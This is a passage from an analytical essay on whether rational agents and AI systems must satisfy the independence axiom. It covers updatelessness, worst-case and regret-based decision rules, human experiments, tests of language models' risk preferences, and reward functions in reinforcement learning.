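Garrabrant's defence of the couple relies on updatelessness. An updateless agent keeps the standpoint it had before observing anything, so it still cares about possible worlds that its observations rule out. Updatelessness grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom.

Wei Dai (2009) argued in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the independence axiom makes no sense for uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Only one vaccine works, nobody knows which, and you want at least one of you to be immune.

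If you treat being the original as an even chance, button C is a half-and-half mixture of A and B. A and B are equally good, so independence implies that C is no better than either. But if both of you press A, there is only an even chance that anyone becomes immune, whereas if both press C, one of you certainly does. Dai argues that getting vaccine A has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what happens to the other person. Expected utility still works if each outcome describes what happens to both people. Pressing C then leads to the best outcome, and the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice.

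In a reply, Vladimir Nesov claimed that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. For example, a fair coin might decide which of two agents comes to exist. Whichever exists can produce 10 units of what it values or 20 units of what the other would have valued. Before the toss, the expected output for each set of values is 5 units if each agent would serve itself and 10 if each would serve the other. A commenter objected that once the coin has landed, nothing the agent does can bring it a benefit in the other world. Nesov answered by evaluating the two strategies from before the toss, which is itself an ordinary expected-utility calculation.

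About two months later, Dai proposed updateless decision theory. In a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalls that the theory used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder, and says that, as far as Dai knows, the right replacement is still an open problem. The post itself quotes a stronger claim from Garrabrant in 2022, that every known argument for utility functions assumes agents stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. Garrabrant concludes that updatelessness should have led people to realize that "all of utility theory is wrong".

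### Paying after losing the toss

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging tests this claim. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $Z only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent knows it.

An agent that considers only what can still happen refuses to pay. An updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing as they looked before the toss. Paying gives an even chance of gaining $Z or losing $100, and refusing changes nothing. The risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² values paying at −100 + r(1/2) × (Z + 100), which is Z/4 − 75.

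| Rule for ranking policies | Condition for paying | Pays if Z = 250? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear in money | Z > 100 | yes |
| Expected log utility, starting with $1,000 | Z > 111.11 | yes |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | Z > 300 | no |

All three agents are updateless, but only the risk-weighted one violates independence over policies. Updatelessness determines the standpoint from which an agent compares its policies. It doesn't determine how the agent ranks the resulting lotteries, which could be by expected utility or by another rule.

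On tails alone, the agent that pays would rather keep $100 than give it away, but it prefers to pay once the chance of heads is mixed in. This reversal doesn't violate independence, because the axiom covers only mixtures with the same third lottery. Here the heads branch yields $Z if the agent's policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse.

The agent does violate separability, even if it maximizes expected utility. In the decision trees of earlier sections, an expected-utility maximizer could satisfy both independence and separability because its choice on one branch had no effect on the payoffs of another. With a predictor, a choice on one branch can affect the payoffs of another.

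A narrower version of Garrabrant's point is right. Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pumps rely on separability, so they give an updateless agent no reason to satisfy independence, though they give it no reason to violate the axiom either. A violation is also harder to define, because an updateless agent makes only one choice, when it selects its policy. Even if it later faces both of Allais's pairs of gambles, that policy already covers them and yields a single overall lottery. To find a violation, we have to ask what the agent would have chosen from a different set of policies.

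Most formal work on updatelessness has kept expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time. It covers several versions of updateless decision theory, and the agent maximizes expected utility in all of them.

### Bargaining between hypotheses about human values

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* combines updatelessness with a product to address one way an updateless AI can fail to learn what people want. Suppose the AI knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and will soon find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The best policy is to find out which one humans value and make that, for an expected value of 95.

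Now suppose that, under each possible set of values, what the AI makes in the world where humans want the other thing also counts. A policy of always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average. A policy of making what humans value in each world still averages 95. An updateless expected-utility maximizer will therefore make rainbows even after it learns that humans want puppies.

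Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Each hypothesis's gain from a policy is how much better the policy does for it than an ordinary updating agent would have done, and the AI maximizes the product of the gains. In the example, the updating agent achieves 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. Making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so no policy improves on both baselines, and the AI won't go below either. If puppies were easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, both hypotheses could gain by having the AI make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world.

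Demski says that this proposal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, unlike Garrabrant's rule. No other policy improves on the selected one for every hypothesis, so by the complete class theorem the selected policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, though not for the ones the AI started with. But this distinguishes the proposal from Garrabrant's rule less clearly than it seems to. With an 80% chance of California, Garrabrant's couple chooses as if they maximized a sum in which Alice's utility counts 2.9 times as much as Bob's. If they only have to choose between Atlanta and Boston and can toss a coin, the two utilities count equally. Each choice fits expected utility, and the violation appears only when choices in different problems are compared, so an AI that selects a single policy once never displays it.

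Geometric UDT's main weakness is that it fails when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can produce gains under both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero. The rule then assigns no value even to policies that would produce gains under every other hypothesis and leave these two unchanged. Demski expects such pairs to be common if machine learning generates the hypotheses.

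### Maximizing growth

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed ergodicity economics, which evaluates a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. Suppose that in each round of a game, a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a single player loses about 5% a round in the long run. After 100 rounds, the average across players is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about 0.5% of it left. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round gets the highest long-run growth rate, about 0.6% a round.

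When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the theory ranks bets by the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. When they are fixed sums, it ranks bets by the expected change in wealth. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this violates independence, because an agent's preference between gambles A and B can depend on whether the third gamble mixed with both makes the whole process multiplicative or additive.

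Commenters replied that in a fixed multiplicative setting the agent makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence by construction. Ranking lotteries by the geometric average of wealth gives the same order as ranking them by expected log wealth. Garrabrant's rule is different because it takes an ordinary average for each party before multiplying the averages together.

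The post's author answered that the two agents diverge when the dynamics are additive, meaning that the stakes don't scale with wealth. Suppose a player with $1,000 can repeatedly toss a coin to win $500 or lose $400. If the stakes scale with wealth, a player following the growth rule rejects the bet, because the bet shrinks wealth by about 5% a round. If the sums are fixed, that player accepts, because the bet adds $50 a round on average. A player with logarithmic utility rejects both versions, but would accept the fixed sums with more than $2,000. As wealth grows over a long series of such bets, this second player becomes nearly indifferent to their risk. One commenter thought logarithmic utility also served growth better when additive bets are large, because an agent indifferent to risk can lose everything.

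The rankings do diverge, but this isn't clearly a violation of independence. The axiom restricts a single ranking of lotteries over final outcomes, whereas the growth rule has one ranking for each kind of process, and each of the two rankings above satisfies independence. Showing a violation would require a ranking of mixtures in which chance decides whether the process is additive or multiplicative. A commenter asked how an agent should choose in this case, when it doesn't yet know which kind of bets it will face. Another thought that completeness fails instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of process. The author replied that each gamble gets its own transformation. But one transformation yields dollars per round and the other a percentage per round, so the theory needs a further rule to compare them.

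The post also presents the growth maximizer as a resolute agent that escapes Gustafsson's dilemma because its aim never changes. The agent does escape the dilemma in a fixed multiplicative setting, but only because it acts there as an expected-utility maximizer and so has no incentive to depart from its plan.

### Judging an act by its worst case

*On The Independence Axiom* also tries to explain the common preferences about Ellsberg's urn in terms of growth. If an agent bets a fraction f of its wealth and wins with probability p, its growth rate is p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). For a given f, this is linear in p, not concave as the post says, so the average over all possible urns equals the growth rate for the average urn. The post is therefore wrong that not knowing p lowers the average growth rate, and the growth rule gives an agent no reason to avoid unknown probabilities.

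Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does. The agent has a set C of probability distributions over states, and it judges an act f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

If winning has a utility of 1, the bets on Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, score as follows:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
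|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

The agent therefore has the common preferences. When the odds are known, all the distributions agree and the agent maximizes expected utility, so it doesn't make the Allais choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem replaces full independence with certainty independence, which requires that mixing two acts with a third preserve their ranking only when the third act gives the same result in every state. Mixing in such an act changes the expected utility of both acts in the same way under every distribution, so it can't change which distribution is worst for either. Another of their axioms requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either, which makes preferences quasiconcave.

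Mixing two bets with the same uncertain bet can reverse the agent's preference between them, because the uncertain bet can hedge one of them. Suppose the agent mixes the bet on red half and half with a bet on yellow, and does the same with the bet on black. The mixture with red has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/6. The mixture with black wins half the time whenever the ball isn't red, so its chance of winning is exactly 1/3, and the agent now prefers it.

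These reversals cause trouble when information arrives in stages. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2013) illustrates the problem with an investor whose uncertainty has the same structure as the urn. Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose between red and black. The agent plans to choose black if yellow also wins, and red if yellow loses. Once it knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations offer the same bets. If it updates every distribution in its set, red's chance lies between 1/3 and 1 and black's between 0 and 2/3, so it chooses red in both situations and abandons its plan to choose black.

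In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that restricting the set of distributions can remove the conflict. The set must be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the agent's possible beliefs about what it will learn and its possible beliefs after learning it. The agent can then find the worst case one stage at a time and get the same answer as when it evaluates the whole plan.

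In the urn example, the chance that the ball isn't yellow and the chance that it's red if it isn't yellow can each be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. If we allow every combination, the overall chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case chance of "black or yellow" falls to 0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The agent now plans to choose red in both situations and carries out its plans, but it no longer has the preferences the rule was meant to allow.

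Hill argues that the conflict depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it thinks it might also learn nothing, its original choice covers two later situations, and it can prefer red in one and black in the other without contradicting itself. On this view, anyone with the usual preferences about the urn isn't expecting to learn only whether the ball is yellow. This answers the charge of inconsistency when the agent and the theorist have different decision trees in mind. Once they agree on the tree, Hill also requires rectangular beliefs.

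### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel adapted worst-case rules for AI in their theory of infra-Bayesianism. The real world is too complicated for an AI to have a complete description of it among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis in the theory is therefore a set of distributions, which may specify some features of the world and leave others open. If the true distribution is in the set, the AI's policy has at least the expected utility that the rule assigns to it.

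The theory can also avoid the conflict over the urn by changing what the agent does when it learns something. The agent records, for each distribution, how much expected utility its plan would have yielded in the cases now ruled out. It then adds this amount to the value of each remaining option under that distribution before looking for the worst case.

Let y be the unknown chance of yellow, between 0 and 2/3. If yellow wins too, the ruled-out case contributes y to the value of each bet. Red is worth 1/3 + y, with a worst case of 1/3, and black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, so the agent chooses black as planned. If yellow loses, the ruled-out case contributes nothing. Red is worth 1/3 and black has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses red as planned. The agent therefore keeps both of the usual preferences, but it gives up separability because it still counts the ruled-out case, as Machina's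 formula does for known risks.

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they can be extremely pessimistic. The agent considers a bet on black worthless, although black might make up two-thirds of the balls. The rule is reasonable only if the set of distributions is well chosen, because if the set contained every possible distribution, the agent would judge each act only by its worst possible result.

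A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* mentions a milder alternative, called multiplier preferences. The agent has a single best-guess distribution p and imagines that nature can replace it with a worse one, q, but must pay a cost that grows with the distance D(q‖p) between them:

V(f) = min over q of [expected utility of f under q + θ × D(q‖p)].

With the standard measure of distance, V equals −θ times the log of the average of e^(−u/θ) under p, so the agent ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility maximizer with the utility function −e^(−u/θ) would. An agent that distrusts all probabilities equally therefore satisfies independence and is only more averse to risk, although the commenter lists this rule among those that violate independence.

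## What counts as a violation, and what tests of people and language models show

Multiplier preferences are consistent with independence under a suitable utility function, although they appear to violate it. Whether the Allais choices violate independence similarly depends on how outcomes are defined. Lotteries B, C and D can all pay nothing, but only a person who gets nothing from B has turned down a sure million. If getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a different outcome from just getting nothing, someone who picks A and D may satisfy independence.

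### Redescribing the outcomes

*On The Independence Axiom* uses this difference to defend the Allais choices. Even a 1% risk of nothing matters a lot in B because the chooser gives up a sure million to take it. The post presents this as a reason to violate independence, but it is a better reason to deny that the choices violate it. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.3 as before, and let "nothing after turning down a sure million" have its own utility of −x. B is then worth 1.02 − 0.01x, which is less than A's 1 whenever x is above 2. C and D are still worth 0.11 and 0.13, so the agent maximizes expected utility by picking A and D. The algebra that seemed to rule out every utility function works only if getting nothing has the same utility in both pairs.

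This move can excuse almost anything. Omohundro's driver, who goes in circles between three cities, could say that Berkeley reached from San Francisco is a different outcome from Berkeley reached from Palo Alto. If the description of an outcome may include every feature of the choice, no outcome occurs in two choices. Independence and transitivity constrain preferences across choices, so they would then rule out no behavior, and a forecast that AI systems will satisfy them would not predict what those systems will do.

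Redescription also creates strange lotteries, and Schwarz pointed out that an agent may have no real preferences about lotteries of this kind. One of them gives an 89% chance of "nothing after turning down a sure million" to someone who was never offered a million. The expected-utility theorem requires the agent to rank that lottery too.

A middle position permits redescribing outcomes, but only under rules that everyone accepts before looking at the choices. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule under which two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Machina's mother may then distinguish a treat that Abigail won fairly from one she was simply given, but the driver needs a better reason than the route to distinguish two outcomes. This rule gives the axiom content again, but whether the Allais choices violate it now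 depends on whether it is reasonable to care about regret over a missed million, and we cannot determine that from axioms about lotteries.

### Utilities over what would have happened

Another kind of rule lists in advance which facts an outcome may include. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) let an outcome include the decision, its result, the results that other decisions would have had, and background facts such as a patient's age. A doctor can then count a death that the standard treatment would have prevented as worse than one that would have happened anyway. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still applies to lotteries over these longer descriptions.

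Koch and colleagues apply this to a variant of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Over money alone this violates independence, because the options in the second pair are those in the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed in. Now suppose that a payment y, when the other option would have paid z, has the value

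y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

The economist David Bell proposed this form to capture regret. With λ = 0.003, and lotteries that pay off independently of each other, the values are:

| Option chosen | Option rejected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | 1,580 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | −820 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | −23,664 |

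The agent makes the usual choices, and independence doesn't forbid them because the two options in the second pair no longer have a part in common. If the $4,000 lottery wins and the $3,000 lottery loses, someone who chose the first gets $4,000 and someone who chose the second doesn't.

This rule makes predictions, but some look wrong. With λ = 0.003, missing out on $1,000 is as bad as losing $19, while missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. The agent would turn down a sure $100 for a 1% chance of $4,000. At λ = 0.002 the regret is milder, but the agent then prefers the 80% chance of $4,000 to the sure $3,000, so the rule no longer produces the pattern.

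Critics have also complained that such utilities recommend absurd acts. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If a utility function gives a life saved by picking the safer gun only half the weight of a death caused by picking it, it recommends the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues answer with a judge who must choose between releasing an arrestee and imposing cash bail. With the same numbers, bail prevents a new arrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%, and the judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes. This example shows that the formula can suit some decisions, but the recommendation about the guns is still bad, so a utility function can satisfy the axioms without being sensible.

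The paper's most useful part is a fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires indifference between two prospects if they involve the same decision in the same circumstances and give the same chances for its result, whatever the other decisions would have brought. Adding it to the original four axioms restores ordinary utility. Two people who disagree about the Allais choices can therefore both accept independence and disagree only about this axiom.

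Even if outcomes are redescribed to include regret, an agent that hates to end up with nothing after turning down $1 million would still pay $10,000 to cancel the offer in Gustafsson's scheme. By its own standards, the agent gets something for the money, because it avoids the risk of that regret. But if it manages someone else's money, the owner may not care about the agent's regret and would see the payment only as a loss.

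### People who stand by their violations

Whether people regard their violations as errors is a question for experiments. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested 237 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn in three stages:

1. Subjects decided, for each of four axioms, whether to let it choose for them in a problem they had not yet seen. The instructions called the axioms "choice assistants".
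2. They made 20 choices between pairs of lotteries that paid up to €60. The choices gave them two opportunities to violate each axiom.
3. They saw their own choices beside what each axiom would have picked. They could then change their choices, their verdict on the axiom, both or neither.

One randomly drawn decision determined each subject's payment. The axioms included transitivity and the rule that a dominating lottery is better. Consistency requires people to treat two lotteries alike if both give the same sums with the same probabilities. Branch independence, like Savage's sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore what two lotteries share, and the Allais choices violate it.

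Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the subject ultimately rejected the axiom and still violated it, and as a mistake if the subject ultimately endorsed the axiom and changed their choices to satisfy it.

| Axiom | Endorsed it at the start | Violated it at least once | Intentional share of clear violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
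| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Four axioms and 237 subjects gave 948 cases. In 59% of them the subject never violated the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was ambiguous. Of the remaining 240 cases, 167 (about 70%) were intentional.

The method favours that result to some extent. A violation counts as intentional if the subject declined the axiom at the start, violated it and then changed nothing, but it counts as a mistake only if the subject goes back and corrects something. Subjects who were simply too tired to make changes would therefore seem to have violated the axiom on principle. But in 49 of the 167 intentional cases, the subject had endorsed the axiom and withdrew the endorsement after seeing the conflict, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

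An earlier experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found that most violations were mistakes. It examined revisions only by people who had first endorsed the axiom, and it presented the standard axioms alongside implausible ones. When Herweg and colleagues restrict their own data to initial endorsers, the share of branch independence violations that are intentional falls from 91% to 62.5%, which is not significantly more than half. So the overall figure of 70% depends a good deal on who is included. In both the full sample and this subset, people defend violations of branch independence more often than violations of the other axioms.

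Regret could explain this, and the experimenters picked lotteries where regret would give people a reason to violate the axioms. The main displays showed which payments went together, so subjects could see what they might miss. Another 112 subjects saw each lottery listed separately, without that information. Of these, 47% violated branch independence, compared with 40% in the main experiment, and 86.5% of the clear violations were still intentional. If regret over particular missed payments were the main cause, hiding the pairing should have reduced the violations. Redescribing outcomes in terms of regret therefore probably explains only some of the violations.

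Other apparent violations may be noise. Economists call the usual pattern in pairs like the $3,000 and $4,000 choices the common ratio effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with this effect. But random errors can produce the same pattern in an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose such a person prefers the sure $3,000 and picks it 80% of the time. In the second pair, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, so under a standard model of noise the person picks the $3,000 lottery 59% of the time. The usual pattern then appears in 33% of trials and its reverse in 12%, though the underlying preferences satisfy independence. Researchers who asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them found little support for a systematic effect in the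 aggregate.

### Do larger models come closer to expected utility?

Noise matters even more for language models, which usually sample their answers at random. In one of the first tests, all of them small, Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*, told ChatGPT that the user preferred a watch to an egg. They then asked whether the user should choose a coin flip between a watch and a computer or one between an egg and a computer. ChatGPT recommended the flip with the watch, and it switched when they reversed the preference. It failed their two questions about transitivity. These prompts test whether a model can apply an axiom to someone else's stated preferences, not whether its own choices satisfy the axiom. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) recounts that the older GPT-3 overvalued certainty, as people do in the Allais choices,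 and that later tests found weaker biases in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, contains the best-known evidence about the effect of model size. The researchers used forced choices to estimate each model's utilities for a set of outcomes and for lotteries over them. Some lotteries had stated probabilities, while others were descriptions of uncertain situations whose probabilities the model had to infer. For both kinds, the average gap between a lottery's estimated utility and the expected utility of its outcomes was smaller in larger models.

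This is evidence of a trend towards expected utility, but a small average gap can hide the Allais pattern. An agent that valued A, C and D at their expected utilities but undervalued B by 0.03 would pick A and D, even though its average error would be less than 0.01. The trend is also disputed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the details of such forced choices and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models are. Models with time to reason were less incoherent than models with reasoning turned off.

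In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning helps. They tested several families of models on all four axioms and scored independence as the share of cases in which mixing in a third lottery left the model's preference unchanged. Their sample prompt offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, and instructs the model to maximize its monetary gain.

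That question can't distinguish expected utility from its rivals, because the $30 option dominates the other. The agent with the square-root V would choose it, and so would Gul's disappointment-averse agent. A wrong answer would reveal confusion, not an unusual attitude to risk. Better evidence comes from Tak and colleagues, who had the model choose between gambles and sure sums without giving it a goal. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B weighted probabilities almost linearly and came close to maximizing expected money. Yet it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn.

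Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report a trend in the opposite direction. They asked twelve older models classic psychology questions, 100 times each. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people and departed further from expected utility. All four large, advanced models avoided unknown odds in all 100 trials. Telling models to act as rational investors reduced the human-like answers only slightly.

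For one of these questions, whether the answers violate expected utility depends on the disputed definition of outcomes. In one scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between a total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the sure gain in the first scenario and the gamble in the second, while Llama 3 70B always chose the sure option in both. Bini and colleagues count switching from the sure option to the gamble as a clear violation of expected utility, which is correct if outcomes are final sums. If outcomes are gains and losses, an expected-utility maximizer could make both choices, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat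 the scenarios as completely separate.

The two trends are compatible, since one concerns an average over many lotteries and the other concerns questions that psychologists chose because people answer them inconsistently.

Fitting formulas to a model's choices also gives mixed results. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a version of prospect theory fitted eight of nine models best. When a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, most models took the gamble in only 11–38% of trials. An expected-utility maximizer would also prefer the sure sum if it valued each additional amount of money less than the last, so this preference alone is not a violation. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct across the probability triangle and found a pattern that resembled the predictions of neither expected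 utility nor cumulative prospect theory.

### What a model's stated choice reveals

All these results assume that a model's answers express a single ranking of lotteries. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* gives a reason to doubt this. Its author made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using 28 pairs of gambles. In a typical case, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the safer lead first, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the riskier one. No single V produces both answers. Asking for valuations may avoid the noise that distorts paired choices, but with these models it can also change which gamble ranks higher.

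A language model's choice sometimes depends on where the options appear. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B showed a severe bias towards one position when the two portfolios were identical. The same models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a separate axiom under which adding an option must not change the choice between two others. All the models satisfied stochastic dominance, so their answers were far from random.

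A more basic problem is that a model's stated preference may be a guess about what the questioner wants, and it needn't predict what the same model would do as an agent with a budget to spend. Tak and colleagues print a reasoning trace from a model asked whether it would rather receive $20 or $30. The reasoning goes from the point that an AI can't receive money, to what the user might expect, to the conclusion "Indifferent", but the model's final answer was that it preferred the $30.

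Memorized answers are another possible explanation. The Allais choices appear in many textbooks, along with both the usual human answer and the one that expected utility recommends. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) therefore used newly written scenarios and compared them with purely mathematical versions. Its author suggests that models acquire human attitudes to risk along with human language. If so, new wording removes the memorized answer but leaves the attitude, which would count as a real disposition because it carries over to unfamiliar choices. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg game, Nicholas Bernoulli's gamble with an infinite average payoff. A model can easily copy the modest bids that people make, so the paper tests whether its bids remain coherent when the structure of the game changes.

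How a model learns the odds may also matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models risky choices, either stating the odds or leaving the models to infer them from past results, and ran a matching experiment on people. The models fell into two clusters, reasoning models and conversational models, so a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

A convincing test of independence would have to describe outcomes in terms of something the system works towards, such as tasks completed, and state whether the system will learn what the rejected option would have produced. It would also have to repeat each question often enough to separate preference from noise. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) adds that a tester should keep the model in one role throughout, since there is little reason to expect its choices as a forecaster to agree with its choices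 as a shopper. Andrews would count it as a violation if rewording a problem makes a model's choices inconsistent, which is fair as long as the wordings describe the same outcomes.

Andrews recommends a test that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The model divides a budget among assets that each pay out in a different state of the world, and the tester varies the prices. The choices pass if and only if a single set of probabilities and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function can explain them all. A model that passes might still violate independence in other choices, but no further test of the same data could show that it isn't an expected-utility maximizer. Andrews found no study that had tried this on a language model. Failure would not necessarily be a defect, because the test also rules out the aversion to unknown odds that Bini and Tak observed, and some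 designers may want that caution in a system that faces real uncertainty.

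## Whether training and competition would remove violations of independence

Even if violations of independence are rationally permissible, AI systems might lose them. Developers train systems to maximize reward, exploiters could take money from a system that chooses inconsistently, and companies could replace a system that does worse than its rivals. However, some of these pressures favour violations.

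### What a reward function assumes

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of such a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences can be expressed this way.

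They consider lotteries over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions. Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, including independence. These axioms already imply a utility u for every history, and a designer could set the reward for each step to the change in u from that step. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it could require remembering the entire history.

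A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. Suppose an agent will experience one of two histories with equal probability, and a step t must come before one of them. Without discounting, the axiom requires the agent not to care which history gets the extra step. With discounting, placing t in front of two histories shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t). Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by an expected utility of the form

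u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

A designer who writes down a reward function has therefore already accepted independence for histories. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) urges designers to be aware of what they give up by doing so, because some ordinary goals violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible on average without exceeding its energy budget on average. A fast route earns $10 and uses one unit too much, a slow route earns $4 and exactly meets the budget, and waiting earns nothing and saves one unit. The slow route is better than the fast one because the fast one exceeds the budget. But if the taxi waits half the time, the fast route becomes better, since it earns $5 on average within the budget and the slow route earns only $2. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example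 to show that goals with constraints on averages can violate independence.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that dislikes variance in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance strongly enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this behaviour. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding information to the state. That solves this problem, but the agent's preferences also violate independence. If it scores options by subtracting three times the variance from the mean, it prefers 1 to 0, yet it prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

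None of this shows that a system trained on reward will satisfy independence. Suppose a designer rewards a system for its choice among the Allais lotteries rather than for the prize it wins, and sets each reward equal to the lottery's square-root V. The system gets 1 for choosing A, 0.92 for B, −0.833 for C and −0.819 for D, so it maximizes expected reward by choosing A over B and D over C. Its training objective satisfies independence over histories, because a history records which lottery the system chose, but its choices among lotteries over money violate independence.

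Developers create rewards of this kind whenever people rate a system's advice before anyone knows how it turned out. If the raters like advice to take A and D, training will reinforce it. Training also shapes only behaviour that affects reward, so a system that maximizes reward on every training task could still rank unfamiliar gambles by some other rule.

### Optimizing one step at a time

Computation provides a different reason to expect independence. Many methods in reinforcement learning build on dynamic programming, which works backwards. It finds the best action at the last step, then the best action at the step before, taking the later choice as settled, and so on. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which measures of total reward this method can maximize exactly when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting.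 They proved that any such measure must have two properties:

- Independence: if one distribution of total reward scores higher than another, mixing both with a third must not reverse the order.
- Translation: adding the same amount to every possible total must not reverse the order either.

The method needs independence because it makes each choice without considering the other branches. In the Allais tree, an algorithm that uses the square-root V picks the million at the second choice and so rules out D, as the sophisticated agent does.

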